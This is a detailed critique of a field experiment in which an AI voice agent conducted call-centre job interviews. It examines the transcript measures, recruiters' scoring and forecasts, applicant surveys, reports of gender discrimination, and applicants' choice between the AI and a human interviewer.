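If AI interviews gave recruiters better information, the difference should show up in what people said. PSG gave Jabarian and Henkel transcripts for 34,109 applications, but no audio. For the August 2025 version of the paper, they measured how much of the 14-topic guide each interview covered, how it ended and how the applicant spoke.

Of the 29,221 transcripts from the AI and human groups, only 1,891 come from the human group. Transcripts exist for 14% of the human group's applications and 68% of the AI group's. Many human interviews must have gone untranscribed, because recruiters logged an interview score for 4,661 applications in that group. The researchers don't explain why some interviews lack transcripts. Random assignment made the full groups alike, but it doesn't make the transcribed parts of them comparable. If PSG mostly recorded telephone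 calls, for example, the human transcripts would leave out many walk-in applicants, who met recruiters face to face and were more likely to get an offer.

### How the researchers classified the interviews

The study mostly used a language model to read the transcripts. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash marked each line as the interviewer's or the applicant's and removed names and other personal details. With further prompts, a model identified which of the 14 topics each interview covered and classified the interview as one of ten types.

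According to the paper, a topic counts as covered only if the interviewer asks about it and the applicant replies with at least three content words, including a keyword for that topic. If a recruiter states the pay range and the applicant just says "okay", pay doesn't count. However, the prompt in the appendix contains neither this rule nor the keywords. It instructs the model to ignore brief mentions and otherwise leaves the decision to the model, so the topic counts may be based on a looser standard than the main text suggests.

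The model classified each interview as a whole using the transcript, the length of the call, the topic count and the applicant's group. It first checked for something that had stopped the conversation, such as a dropped line, and then for a failed requirement. If it found neither, it could label the interview "comprehensive", which required a natural opening and closing, at least eight topics and an engaged applicant.

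Jabarian and Henkel had to tell the model who had conducted each interview so that it wouldn't attribute a software crash to a human recruiter. But this information could also have influenced its other labels, for instance by making it more likely to label an AI interview as thorough. They write that they combined several prompting techniques to make the classification accurate, but they report no comparison with labels from human readers. It would have been useful to have people label a few hundred transcripts without knowing which group each came from, and to compare their labels with the model's.

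### Topics covered and types of interview

AI interviews covered 6.78 topics on average, and human interviews covered 5.53. Half of the AI interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the human interviews.

The AI's average of 6.78 topics combines many short interviews with many long ones. If half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, the other half must have averaged fewer than four. The researchers' chart shows that most AI interviews either stopped within the first three topics or reached ten or eleven, while human interviews were more evenly spread.

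The share of interviews that were comprehensive differs much less, at 42% for the AI and 39% for recruiters. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.7 to 5.3 percentage points. The difference grows to 4.8 points with the same controls that the researchers used for job offers.

| Type of interview | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 42% | 39% |
| Ended because the applicant failed a requirement | 7% | 25% |
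| Applicant unavailable to talk | 14% | 9% |
| Applicant disengaged | 12% | 7% |
| Telephone failure | 11% | 10% |
| AI system failure | 7% | 0% |
| Applicant refused to talk to an AI | 5% | 0% |
| Other | 1% | 11% |

The "other" category includes interviews that weren't in English. Jabarian and Henkel don't say how much of the 11% these make up, but recruiters in the Philippines may sometimes have switched to a local language while the AI kept to English. That would make the two sets of transcripts harder to compare, because the speech measures count English words such as "because" and "you know".

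### Refusals and system failures

In 5% of AI interviews, the applicant said they didn't want to continue with an AI. In another 7%, the voice agent stalled, crashed, stopped responding or repeated itself until the interview broke down. Across the roughly 27,300 AI-group transcripts, these rates come to about 1,400 refusals and 1,900 failures. These applicants still count in the AI group, so the 12% gain in offers already reflects these losses.

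Both rates probably underestimate how common the underlying problems are. The model counted a refusal only if the applicant stated it. Someone who disliked the idea of an AI interview but said "I'm driving, can you call me later?" would count as unavailable, and someone who gave one-word answers would count as disengaged. Unavailability and disengagement were both more common in AI interviews. Some applicants may have been making excuses, but others may really have been busy, since the voice agent could call at any hour.

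The 7% also excludes interviews that recovered from a fault, such as those in which Anna asked the same question twice but still reached the closing remarks. The model had to distinguish software crashes from bad phone lines using only the text. The rate of telephone failures was nearly the same in both groups, which suggests that the AI's crashes were in addition to ordinary phone line problems.

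Refusals, crashes, telephone failures, unavailable applicants and disengaged applicants together account for 49% of AI interviews and 26% of human interviews. The AI still produced a slightly larger share of comprehensive interviews, since it so rarely ended an interview because an applicant didn't meet a requirement.

### Interviews that recruiters cut short

Recruiters stopped a quarter of their interviews because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, for example by living too far from the site. Jabarian and Henkel divide these endings by how far the interview had got:

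| When the interview ended | Topics covered | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0–2 | 4% | 12% |
| Midway | 3–7 | 1% | 10% |
| Late | 8 or more | 2% | 3% |

Such endings lower a recruiter's topic count without losing useful information. Once a recruiter knows that an applicant can't get to the site, asking about pay and education would add two topics to the transcript but wouldn't help with the decision.

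A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that an interview covers one topic if it ends early, five if it ends midway and ten if it runs its full course. If recruiters had ended as few interviews early or midway as the AI did, and the rest had run their full course, the human average would have risen by

0.08 × 9 + 0.09 × 5 = 1.17 topics.

The AI and human averages differ by 1.25 topics, so early endings could account for nearly all of the gap. The researchers note the large difference in early endings but don't adjust the topic averages for it. Their statistical controls don't adjust for it either, because they cover only the application and who handled it, not what happened during the interview.

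Refusals and crashes, which human interviews don't have, lower the AI's average, so a fairer comparison would exclude them too. Among the remaining interviews, 52% in each group were comprehensive. By this measure, the AI was no better than a recruiter at conducting a complete interview with a willing, eligible applicant.

The AI seems to have been more thorough than the recruiters in interviews that reached eight topics. According to the chart, about 54% of AI interviews and 40% of human ones covered at least that many. Of these, more than nine in ten AI interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with about six in ten human ones. Early endings can't explain this difference, because few interviews that reached eight topics ended over a failed requirement. Missing transcripts of human interviews could still explain it, if recruiters' fuller interviews were less likely to have a transcript.

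### Controlled variance

In the 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel report that the AI achieved "controlled variance", their term for interviews that follow a common structure but adapt to each applicant. A recruiter can compare two applicants more easily if both have answered the same question about irate customers. An extra question about one applicant's employment gap doesn't spoil the comparison, because that applicant's history prompted it. Variation is unhelpful when it comes from the interviewer, such as when one recruiter asks about plans to return to school and another forgets.

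*When Consistency Beats Intelligence* lists three measures of how closely interviews followed the guide:

- **Topic coverage** is the share of the guide's topics that an interview covers. The averages in the 2025 version work out at 48% of the 14 topics for the AI and 40% for recruiters.
- **Topic order** is the correlation between the order of topics in the interview and in the guide. If an interviewer takes five topics in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, the rank correlation is 0.9. Taking them in reverse gives −1.
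- **Closeness to the guide** is how similar the interviewer's questions are to those in the guide. The guide's sample question on commuting asks where the applicant is based and how long the drive would take. "Where do you live?" is fairly close to that, while a chat about the traffic is not.

An interviewer could do well on all three measures by reading the guide aloud, so they can't show that the AI adapted to applicants. Showing that would require evidence that its follow-up questions changed with people's answers. In the November 2026 video, Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review that the AI had "less variations in the follow-ups", which could mean fewer arbitrary differences between interviews or less attention to what each applicant had said.

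Consistency could improve hiring even if the AI were no better than a good recruiter in any one interview. Suppose how well an applicant comes across depends on their suitability, on luck, and on who interviewed them and how. If suitability and luck each contribute a variance of 1 and the interviewer contributes 0.5, suitability accounts for 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%, of the variance between applicants. Conducting every interview the same way removes the interviewer's 0.5, so suitability's share rises to 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. Jabarian and Henkel expect the benefit to be greatest where a firm divides the same task among many workers, as PSG did with 131 recruiters.

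Older research on human interviewers supports this idea. Jabarian and Henkel cite a 1994 meta-analysis by Michael McDaniel and colleagues as evidence that recruiters identify talent better in structured interviews than in unstructured ones. But PSG's recruiters already had a structured guide, so the AI could reduce only the variation that remained. They also judged the interviews they had conducted themselves. A recruiter who knows they asked an unusually hard question can take that into account when judging the answer, which reduces the harm from the variation.

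Jabarian attributes recruiters' inconsistency to fatigue. He said in the video that a recruiter may do well in the morning and be less consistent later. Comparing the same recruiter's interviews at the start and end of a shift would be an easy test of this, but the 2025 paper does not include that comparison.

The topic counts in that paper also complicate the claim that the AI was more consistent. Based on percentages read off the chart, the number of topics varied more in AI interviews, with a standard deviation of about 4.2 compared with 3.6 for human ones, because so many of the AI's calls broke down near the beginning. Among interviews that reached eight topics, the AI's varied less, and more than four in five of them covered ten or eleven. "Controlled variance" describes these longer interviews much better than it describes the full set of calls.

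### From the conversation to the job offer

To connect the transcripts to hiring, Jabarian and Henkel first look for features of human interviews that predict a job offer, then check whether AI interviews have more of those features.

In human interviews, applicants were 34 percentage points more likely to get an offer if the interview was comprehensive, and 3.6 points more likely for each additional topic covered. Much of this link probably arises because recruiters turn some applicants away partway through the interview, which leaves topics uncovered and rules out an offer.

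The researchers also ran the comparison with controls, including applicants' test scores. This leaves only 667 of the 1,891 human interviews and removes most people who were turned away early, because applicants took the tests after completing the interview. In the remaining interviews, a comprehensive interview raised the chance of an offer by 9.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 19 points. The number of topics was no longer statistically significantly linked to offers, which weakens the case that covering more topics led to more offers.

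For the applicants' speech, the researchers used eight measures:

| Measure | How they calculated it | Link to offers in human interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | Number of times the interviewer spoke and the applicant replied | Positive |
| Vocabulary richness | Different words used, divided by the square root of all words | Positive |
| Syntactic complexity | Subordinate clauses, specific details and explanatory phrases per reply, adjusted for its length | Positive |
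| Discourse markers | Words such as "first" and "because" per minute | None found |
| Filler words | "Uh", "like", "you know" and similar, per minute | None found |
| Style match | Similarity between the applicant's and interviewer's use of function words | None found |
| Applicant's questions | Number of questions the applicant asked | Negative |
| Backchannel cues | Short signals of attention or agreement, such as "mhm" and "okay", per minute | Negative |

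The style match compares how often the interviewer and the applicant use nine kinds of function word, such as articles, pronouns and conjunctions. The score for each kind is 1 minus a fraction, which is the difference between the two speakers' rates divided by their sum. If articles make up 10% of the interviewer's words and 6% of the applicant's, the score is 1 − 4 ÷ 16 = 0.75. The style match is the average of the nine scores.

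In their 2025 paper, Jabarian and Henkel report that AI interviews scored higher on the features that predict offers and lower on the other features. They conclude that the AI drew out more of the speech that recruiters reward, possibly because it prompted applicants consistently and took turns in an orderly way.

The detailed results are less favourable to the AI, because the group averages differ significantly for only six of the eight measures. The two exceptions in the chart appear to be vocabulary richness and the applicant's questions. Jabarian gave a different account of syntactic complexity in Poets&Quants' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, saying that "humans are slightly better" at eliciting it. If he is right, the number of exchanges is the only positive predictor on which the 2025 results clearly favour the AI. The researchers found no significant link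 between filler words and offers, although Poets&Quants lists them among the things that count against applicants.

The number of exchanges is a weak measure of how much an interview reveals about the applicant. Interviews that recruiters cut short have few exchanges and lead to no offer, so the number of exchanges would correlate with offers even if the conversation didn't influence the decision. Some exchanges also reveal almost nothing about the applicant. Anna's standard opening uses three exchanges to establish that the applicant has time to talk, may ask for clarification, and accepts that a human recruiter will make the decision.

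Backchannel cues have a similar problem. The researchers' list includes "yes", which can also be an applicant's answer to a question such as whether they can work nights. Applicants may also say "mhm" less often to a machine because it doesn't need encouragement to keep talking. The AI group would then have fewer backchannel cues even if recruiters learned nothing more about the applicants.

Applicants who asked more questions were less likely to receive offers, which may be because some had trouble following the interview. The count includes requests like "Sorry, could you repeat that?" as well as thoughtful questions about the job. Under PSG's scoring guide, recruiters are supposed to reward relevant questions, and the prompt for comprehensive interviews includes them too.

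Even if the measures are good, their link to offers is a correlation. Fluent applicants probably use richer language and also get more offers, but an interviewer who persuades everyone to talk more doesn't make anyone more fluent. Getting everyone to talk more also doesn't necessarily help recruiters choose, because they need interviews that show differences between applicants, and raising everyone's score could leave those differences unchanged.

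*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns that an AI interviewer can reward a communication style unrelated to job performance. The risk is smaller at a call centre than in most workplaces, because the job is talking to strangers on the telephone. Still, the researchers used recruiters' offers to decide which speech features matter, and recruiters can be wrong about what makes a good employee.

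If comprehensive interviews cause offers, which is a generous assumption, they could explain a substantial part of the AI's gain in offers, but probably not all of it. The AI had 3 more comprehensive interviews per 100, and each would raise the chance of an offer by 34 percentage points, which gives about one extra offer per 100 interviews. With the controls, the figures are 4.8 interviews and 9.5 points, or about half an extra offer. Only 68% of the AI group's applications have a transcript, so the gain would be between three and seven extra offers per 1,000 applicants, compared with ten in the main result.

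In the abstract of the 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel write that the AI's style of interviewing "is associated with" more hiring-relevant information, without claiming that one caused the other. A stronger test would be whether applicants' answers predict who stays in the job, and whether they predict it better when the AI asked the questions. The researchers have both transcripts and employment records for some applicants, but they have only 1,891 human interviews to draw on, and few of those would be with people PSG's clients went on to employ.

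## How recruiters forecast and judged the AI's interviews

After the experiment ended, PSG asked its recruiters to guess how the AI interviews had turned out. The survey took about five minutes, and 173 recruiters completed it. Of these, 133 had reviewed AI interviews and 98 had judged applicants in the experiment. In the August 2025 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel report that 61% expected AI interviews to be of lower quality than human ones. Their forecasts for offers and retention were:

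| Applicants interviewed by AI would have | Lower | Equal | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer rate | 36% | 49% | 15% |
| Retention | 48% | 39% | 13% |

Jabarian and Henkel describe their results as contrary to these forecasts, and only 15% of recruiters predicted more offers. But the most common forecast, an equal offer rate, was wrong by only about one offer per 100 applicants. The median recruiter handled 121 applications during the experiment, which would lead to about 11 offers, too few for anyone to notice a 12% difference.

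PSG asked recruiters how long people who had received an offer would stay, so their retention forecast can't be compared with the 17% gain, which is measured across all applicants. Among people with offers, the AI group's lead in one-month retention was small enough to be due to chance, so the 39% of recruiters who expected no difference may have been right.

Jabarian said on the Chicago Booth Review podcast that "no one believed" AI could do as well as recruiters. But in the survey, 64% of recruiters expected applicants interviewed by AI to get offers at an equal or higher rate than those interviewed by humans.

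Recruiters also had a personal stake in how well the AI did. When Jabarian described their doubts, the podcast's host, Hal Weitzman, asked, "what would anyone say?" In the same survey, 68% of recruiters expected AI to have a major impact on them personally over the next 20 years, and only 12% expected it to help them more than it hurt. Some may have underrated the AI to protect their jobs, while others may have been polite about it because their employer had bought the software and was running the survey. PSG promised confidentiality, but the survey instructions mention no reward for an accurate forecast.

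PSG also asked recruiters who predicted a difference in offers to estimate how many of 1,000 applicants would get an offer after an AI interview if 85 got one after a human interview. The 2025 paper doesn't include their answers, so it is unclear how large a difference they expected.

The forecasts are weak evidence about the AI, but they make it less likely that the results came from recruiters deliberately favouring the applicants it interviewed. The 98 recruiters who took the survey and had judged applicants in the experiment handled 82% of its applications. If most of them thought poorly of AI interviews, they had little reason to favour those applicants.

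### Scores and written comments

Recruiters nevertheless gave higher scores after AI interviews. Walk-in applicants averaged 2.01 out of 3 in the AI group and 1.90 in the human group.

| Interview score, walk-in applicants | AI group | Human group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (good) | 17% | 18% |
| 2 (medium) | 68% | 54% |
| 1 (poor) | 15% | 28% |

The whole gain comes from fewer applicants getting a 1, the lowest score. For every 100 applicants, about 13 fewer got a 1 and about 14 more got a 2, while the share with a 3 hardly changed. According to PSG's scoring guide, a 2 means adequate communication and an uncertain prospect of accepting an offer. AI interviews therefore seem to have reduced the number of applicants recruiters considered poor without increasing the number they considered good.

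Recruiters' written comments were also more favourable for the AI group. A language model classified 31% of the comments on that group as positive and 28% as negative, compared with 24% and 38% for the human group. The prompt included only the comment, with no indication of who had conducted the interview unless the recruiter mentioned it. According to *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, the higher scores and more positive comments also appear in the January 2026 version of the study.

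Jabarian and Henkel base these comparisons on walk-in applicants because recruiters had to log a score for them, whereas scoring remote applicants was optional. Recruiters scored only about one in six remote applicants in the human group, and may have done so mainly when they were turning someone down. Among the remote applicants they scored, recruiters gave a score of 1 to 71% in the human group and 30% in the AI group, a gap that may overstate the AI's advantage.

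Walk-in applications make up a quarter of the sample but led to most of the offers, probably around four-fifths of those in the human group. The scores therefore cover the part of the process where PSG did most of its hiring. They provide less evidence about remote applicants, who had an especially large gain in offers.

### How much the interview counted

Recruiters gave the interview score less weight when the AI had conducted the interview. In the human group, each extra point on the score went with a 25 percentage point higher chance of an offer, or 15 percentage points after controlling for test results, the recruiter, the job and several other factors. If the same had been true of AI interviews, the AI group's 0.11-point advantage in score would have led to between 1.6 and 2.7 more offers per 100 applicants with a score.

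Jabarian and Henkel ran a regression to estimate how an applicant's chance of an offer changes with one score while the others stay the same. The scores came from the interview, the language test and the analytical test. Because the three use different scales, the researchers converted each to standard deviations. The table shows how many percentage points an increase of one standard deviation in each score adds to the chance of an offer.

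| Score | Human group | AI group | Human group, with controls | AI group, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 9.1 | 4.4 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| Language test | 10.8 | 13.6 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Analytical test | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

If an applicant does one standard deviation worse than average in the interview and one better in the language test, their chance of an offer is 1.7 percentage points above average after a human interview (10.8 − 9.1) and 9.2 points above average after an AI interview (13.6 − 4.4).

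The lower weight on the interview is better supported than the greater weight on the language test. With controls, the drop in the interview's weight shrinks from 4.7 to 2.9 points but remains statistically significant, and it also appears when the sample includes remote applicants with a logged score. The greater weight on the language test is only borderline significant with controls and not significant in the larger sample. Recruiters gave the analytical test about the same weight in both groups, so the 2025 abstract's claim that they placed greater weight on "standardized tests" is too broad.

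The regression covers only the 9,965 people who had an interview score and had taken both tests. About 38% of those in the human group got an offer, compared with 8.7% of everyone assigned to that group. The regression therefore shows how recruiters chose among fairly promising applicants, not how they turned away the rest.

The lower weight could reflect how recruiters encountered applicants rather than distrust of the AI. In the human group, recruiters met these walk-in applicants in person. Anything they noticed then, such as a confident manner, could raise both the score and the chance of an offer, strengthening the link between the two. A recruiter working from a recorded phone call gets fewer such impressions.

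The order of scoring and testing may also matter. Benzell and Fradkin presumed that recruiters score their own interviews on the spot, which would be before the applicant takes the tests. A recruiter reviewing an AI interview later may already have the test results. If a good language result makes the interview sound better, the interview score partly repeats the test result and adds less to the decision.

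Jabarian and Henkel looked for signs that recruiters were deliberately weighing AI interviews differently. In the survey, 33% of recruiters said interview performance mattered more than test scores in their decisions, 63% said the two were equally important, and 4% said test scores mattered more. The researchers then repeated the regression separately for recruiters who put the interview first and for the rest. Among those who put it first, the weight on the interview score fell from 14.2 to 5.6 points when the AI had conducted the interview. Among the others, it fell only from 8.7 to 6.6 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

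This pattern would make sense if recruiters who value their own interviews are warier of interviews they didn't conduct. However, the two drops, 5.9 and 2.4 points with controls, don't differ clearly, because the gap between them is about the size of its standard error.

### Test scores in the two groups

The tests provide a way to compare applicants without relying on a recruiter's opinion of the interview. Among walk-in applicants, the average analytical score was 48.1 out of 100 in the AI group and 48.6 in the human group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The human group scored higher on the language test (3.24 to 3.15 out of 6), a small but statistically significant difference that stays at 0.09 when remote applicants are included.

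A gap of 0.09 is equivalent to nine in every 100 people scoring one level lower, for example A2 instead of B1. Judging by the paper's margins of error, a standard deviation on this test is about one level. At the weight recruiters gave the test, the AI group's lower scores would have reduced its offers by about one per 100 people tested, but the group still received more offers.

These results don't support the idea that AI interviews brought forward more able applicants, at least in written English. They don't rule out better hiring either, because they cover everyone who took the test, and the 2025 paper doesn't compare scores among only those who got offers. If people with offers in the AI group had scored as high as those in the human group, that would have been strong evidence against the suspicion that recruiters had lowered their standards.

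The gap may have arisen because the AI turned fewer people away during the interview. When a recruiter ends a conversation because the applicant's English is too weak, that person never takes the language test and can't lower the human group's average. The same person would take the test and score badly if the AI finished the interview. This would also give recruiters a good reason to rely more on the test after AI interviews, since it would do some of the screening they normally do in conversation.

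### Differences among recruiters

Jabarian and Henkel compared the 61 recruiters who had at least 25 applications in each group, and found that 42 of them (69%) made offers to a larger share of the AI group than of the human group. If the interviewer made no difference, a split this uneven would arise by chance only about once in 200 times. They ran this check because 43 of the 131 recruiters handled 90% of all applications, so a few who favored the AI could have produced the overall gain in offers.

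The 19 exceptions weren't necessarily harder on the AI group. A recruiter with 25 human-group applications would make about two offers at the average rate. One offer more or less would change their rate by four percentage points, while the average effect of the AI was about one point. Even if every recruiter had responded to AI interviews in the same way, many would have had a lower offer rate for the AI group by chance.

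Offer rates varied much more from recruiter to recruiter than between the AI and human interviews. Among walk-in applicants, some recruiters made offers to almost nobody and others to nearly half. Recruiters who made many offers after their own interviews also tended to make many after the AI's. The correlation was 0.83 for walk-in applications and 0.47 for remote ones. Some of this variation reflects how strict each recruiter was, but recruiters also worked at different sites and filled jobs for different clients.

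These differences make the results less precise than they first appear. When Jabarian and Henkel account for the tendency of each recruiter's decisions to be similar, the gain in offers is still about 10 per 1,000 applicants, but the 95% interval widens to between 3 and 17. Among people who accepted an offer, the AI group's advantage in starting work becomes 3.5 percentage points, with an interval from just below zero to nearly 8, which weakens one of the better arguments that the AI improved hiring.

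The researchers also asked whether recruiters' experience mattered. Most recruiters had already worked with AI interviews, because PSG had piloted them in the weeks before the experiment. For every 100 additional applications, a recruiter's offer rate was 1.3 percentage points lower in the human group and 0.6 points lower in the AI group. Jabarian and Henkel don't claim that experience caused the lower rates. Recruiters with many remote applications, for example, would have had both a heavy workload and a low offer rate.

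The difference between 1.3 and 0.6 may also come from how the researchers counted applications. They counted each recruiter's applications separately for the two groups, and the AI group was three times as large. A recruiter with 100 more human-group applications than a colleague would typically also have about 300 more AI-group applications. If only total workload mattered, the effect per application would look about a third as strong in the AI group.

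### Better interviews or more cautious scoring

The higher scores could mean that Anna conducted better interviews, or that recruiters judge a record of an interview differently from a conversation they have just had. The scores bunched in the middle, and their variance among walk-in applicants fell by about 30%. If AI interviews had revealed more about applicants, recruiters should have found it easier to tell good applicants from poor ones, and one might expect more 3s and more 1s.

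A recruiter who is unsure how to judge a recorded AI interview might well give it a 2 and then rely on the language test. That would explain both why the scores were bunched and why recruiters gave them less weight. It also fits the survey, in which most recruiters expected AI interviews to be lower quality.

The bunching also fits Jabarian and Henkel's argument in the 2026 version that the AI removes variation caused by differences between interviewers. If so, scores would vary less because they contained less noise. They would be a better guide to the applicant, and recruiters would have been wrong to give them less weight.

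Some of the fall in low scores may reflect how interviews ended rather than how well people spoke. Recruiters cut far more interviews short over a failed requirement than the AI did. A recruiter who turns someone away because of a long commute may log a 1. If the same person completes an AI interview, the reviewer has a full set of answers to score and may give a 2 before rejecting the application for the same reason.

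Employment records could help decide between these explanations. If AI interviews were more informative, a score of 3 rather than 2 should better predict who starts work and stays in AI interviews than in human ones. If recruiters were only being cautious, it should be a worse predictor. The researchers had both scores and employment records, but the 2025 paper doesn't make this comparison. The comparison would cover only people who got an offer, so it could provide little evidence about applicants who scored 1.

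PSG also directly asked recruiters who had reviewed AI interviews whether their standards for these applicants were lower, about the same or higher than for people they had interviewed themselves. It also asked them to rate the quality of the information they got from the AI's interviews. People may not notice or admit their own leniency, but if a large share had reported lower standards, that would have been hard to dismiss. The 2025 paper doesn't report the answers to either question.

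## What applicants said and which interviewer they chose

PSG e-mailed a survey about the interviews to 19,200 applicants, and 2,764 (14%) completed it. In the August 2025 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel report that applicants gave AI and human interviews similar ratings. The main exceptions were that AI interviews felt less natural and led to fewer reports of gender discrimination.

PSG randomly sent people one of two versions. The long version had 23 questions, took about ten minutes and was paid, while the short one had 11 questions, took two minutes and was unpaid. The paper gives the payment as $2, but the invitation in its appendix lists a $4 gift card.

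Few of the survey answers came from the human group. The discrimination question seems to have had about 1,880 respondents from the AI group and 368 from the human group, a ratio of about five to one, although PSG had assigned applicants to the AI and to recruiters at a ratio of three to one. The paper doesn't say whether PSG invited a smaller share of the human group or a smaller share replied. Respondents in the two groups may therefore differ in ways that have nothing to do with the interviewer. Applicants who hung up on Anna are also unlikely to have filled in a survey about the call.

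### Ratings of the interview

Applicants rated how likely they were to recommend the company to a friend as a place to apply for work. The average was 8.97 out of 10 in the AI group and 8.84 in the human group. The p-value of 0.25 implies a 95% interval for the difference from about 0.1 points lower to 0.35 points higher with the AI. Among people who answered, the AI therefore did little or no harm to the firm's reputation. Companies usually turn this question into a Net Promoter Score, which is the share of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the share who answer 6 or below. The paper gives only the averages, which could hide a small group of very unhappy applicants.

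On most other questions, the two groups' answers didn't differ significantly:

| Question | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's knowledge of the company | No clear difference | 0.58 |
| Recruiter's knowledge of the role | No clear difference | 0.11 |
| Whether the applicant's time was valued | No clear difference | 0.24 |
| Relevance of the questions | AI slightly better | 0.044 |
| Stress | No clear difference | 0.65 |
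| Comfort | No clear difference | 0.69 |
| Naturalness | AI worse | 0.014 |
| Suitable follow-up questions | No clear difference | 0.78 |
| Frequency of feedback | No clear difference | 0.25 |
| Fairness | No clear difference | 0.68 |

The paper doesn't give the average ratings behind these p-values, so it is hard to tell how large a difference the survey could have missed. The questions on stress, comfort and fairness appeared only in the long version, so fewer applicants answered them.

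With the recommendation and discrimination questions, this makes 12 comparisons. If the interviewer made no difference to any of them and the answers were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Three were, which is more than chance would usually produce, but none would pass a strict correction for 12 comparisons. Jabarian and Henkel applied such a correction to their transcript measures but don't mention one here.

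The lower rating for naturalness is unsurprising, since Anna introduced itself as an AI. Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review that Anna's voice is so good that people would forget it was an AI if it didn't tell them. The survey can't test that claim, because everyone had been told. Some of the difference may also come from walk-in applicants, who met human recruiters face to face but spoke to Anna by telephone.

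Applicants could add comments at the end of the survey, and 960 people in the two groups did. A language model classified 71% of the AI group's comments as positive and 14% as negative, compared with 52% and 30% for the human group. In a second classification, by topic, 45% of the AI group's comments described a comfortable and positive experience, against 19% of the human group's.

These apparently large differences may rest on only about 54 comments from the human group, a number that fits that group's percentages and the p-value of 0.005. If so, roughly half of the AI group's respondents left a comment, compared with only one in seven of the human group's. Jabarian and Henkel warn that the people who commented may not be typical. Five of the 54 comments would have been about what happened after the interview, which has more to do with how PSG keeps applicants informed than with its interviewers.

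About 4% of comments from applicants in the AI group described problems with the voice agent. One applicant wrote, "when I reply, the AI doesn't fully understand me". Another 6% described problems with the audio or the questions, such as interruptions, compared with 13% in the human group. Only 2% of the AI group's comments expressed a preference for a human interviewer.

### Answers given to please the firm

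Someone waiting to hear about a job has a reason to be polite about the interview. A separate unit ran the survey, and PSG told applicants that their answers were confidential and would not affect any decision, but they may not have believed this.

To check whether flattery affected the answers, PSG randomly varied when it sent the survey invitation. Some applicants received it straight after the interview and others after the final decision, when they had less to gain from flattery. The average recommendation score was 8.98 among the 1,844 people who answered after the interview and 8.91 among the 920 who answered after the decision (p = 0.37). The two groups also rated the recruiter and the interview nearly the same.

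This is reassuring, but the hiring decision could have affected the answers. Applicants might rate the interview higher after an offer and lower after a rejection, which could offset a fall in flattery. Rejected applicants might also stay polite because they hope to apply again.

The test also combines the AI and human groups. Jabarian and Henkel argue that flattery would raise both groups' scores without changing the difference between them. That may not hold if applicants thought PSG especially wanted praise for its new software. A more direct test would compare the gap between the AI and human groups before and after the decision. The published check also leaves out the question about gender discrimination, which produced the survey's most widely quoted result.

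### Reports of gender discrimination

The survey question was "Did you feel discriminated by the recruiter because of your gender identity?" In the AI group, 3.30% of respondents said yes, compared with 5.98% in the human group (p = 0.020).

The paper gives the counts as 62 out of 1,818 people in the AI group and 22 out of 346 in the human group, which would be 3.41% and 6.36%. The published percentages fit if 1,818 and 346 are the numbers who did *not* report discrimination:

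62 ÷ (62 + 1,818) = 3.30%

22 ÷ (22 + 346) = 5.98%

The p-value also fits these larger totals. The mistake barely changes the result, since the AI group's rate is a little over half the human group's either way.

A bigger problem is that few people reported discrimination. In the human group, 22 people did, compared with about 12 if the rate had matched the AI group's, so the finding depends on about ten reports. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from 0.1 to 5.2 percentage points, or from about 11% to 66% in relative terms. If two of the 22 people had answered "no", the p-value would have risen to about 0.065.

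The answers are also hard to interpret. Applicants could reply "not sure", and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers counted those replies. In the AI group, "the recruiter" could mean either Anna or the person who later made the decision. The paper also doesn't say how many of the 84 people were women.

Feeling discriminated against is different from being the victim of a biased decision. A recruiter who asks a woman about her plans for children may make her feel badly treated but still offer her the job. Another recruiter could be friendly to every woman but reject more of them, and the women wouldn't know because applicants can't see how the firm treats anyone else.

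Chicago Booth's article blurs this distinction. It suggests, citing the survey, that Anna lacked some of the bias that other studies have found in AI. Bias in AI usually means that a system scores or selects one group less favourably than another. Anna did not score or select applicants, and the survey recorded only how they felt.

Jabarian was more careful on the school's podcast. He said the researchers had found no bias against women in the human interviews or in the decisions, but that applicants reported discrimination half as often with the AI. By his account, the AI changed how applicants perceived the process rather than correcting a bias in hiring. That would still matter to applicants and to a firm that wants people to apply again.

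The 2025 paper doesn't report offer rates separately for men and women. PSG recorded applicants' gender, so the researchers could compare women's chances of an offer with men's in each group. A smaller gap in the AI group would be evidence that AI interviews reduce bias. With 1,179 offers in the human group, they could detect only a fairly large change in the gap.

### The choice between the AI and a recruiter

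PSG let a fifth of applicants choose their interviewer, and 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI.

| Choice group | Remote | Walk-in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 9,927 | 3,469 | 13,396 |
| Made a choice | 9,659 | 3,420 | 13,079 |
| Chose the AI | 7,885 | 2,370 | 10,255 |
| Share of choices | 82% | 69% | 78% |

Jabarian and Henkel write that most applicants "prefer" an AI interviewer. This is hard to interpret because the two options PSG offered differed in more than the interviewer.

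Remote applicants received an e-mail that linked to a scheduling page. The page said that a call with the AI "can be scheduled at your convenience", while an interview with a person depended on "the human recruiter's availability". An AI interview could begin as soon as the applicant had read the invitation. The wording was accurate, but it presented the AI as the easier option.

If a remote applicant didn't choose within a certain time, Anna called, explained the process and how it worked, then asked which interviewer they wanted. PSG added this step because most applicants had spoken to human recruiters but not to AI voice agents, and a first conversation might put them at ease. But these applicants were already on the phone with one of the two interviewers, and asking for a recruiter would mean ending the call and waiting for another. The paper doesn't report how many people chose during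 this call, so its influence on the 82% is unknown.

A recruiter asked walk-in applicants in person which interviewer they wanted, which might have made it awkward to choose the AI. These applicants were also already at a recruitment site, where a human interviewer may have been free sooner. More than two-thirds still chose the AI, which suggests that the wording of the scheduling page and the call from Anna can't explain the whole result. But the choice was between a telephone call and a face-to-face meeting, and some nervous applicants may have preferred the telephone.

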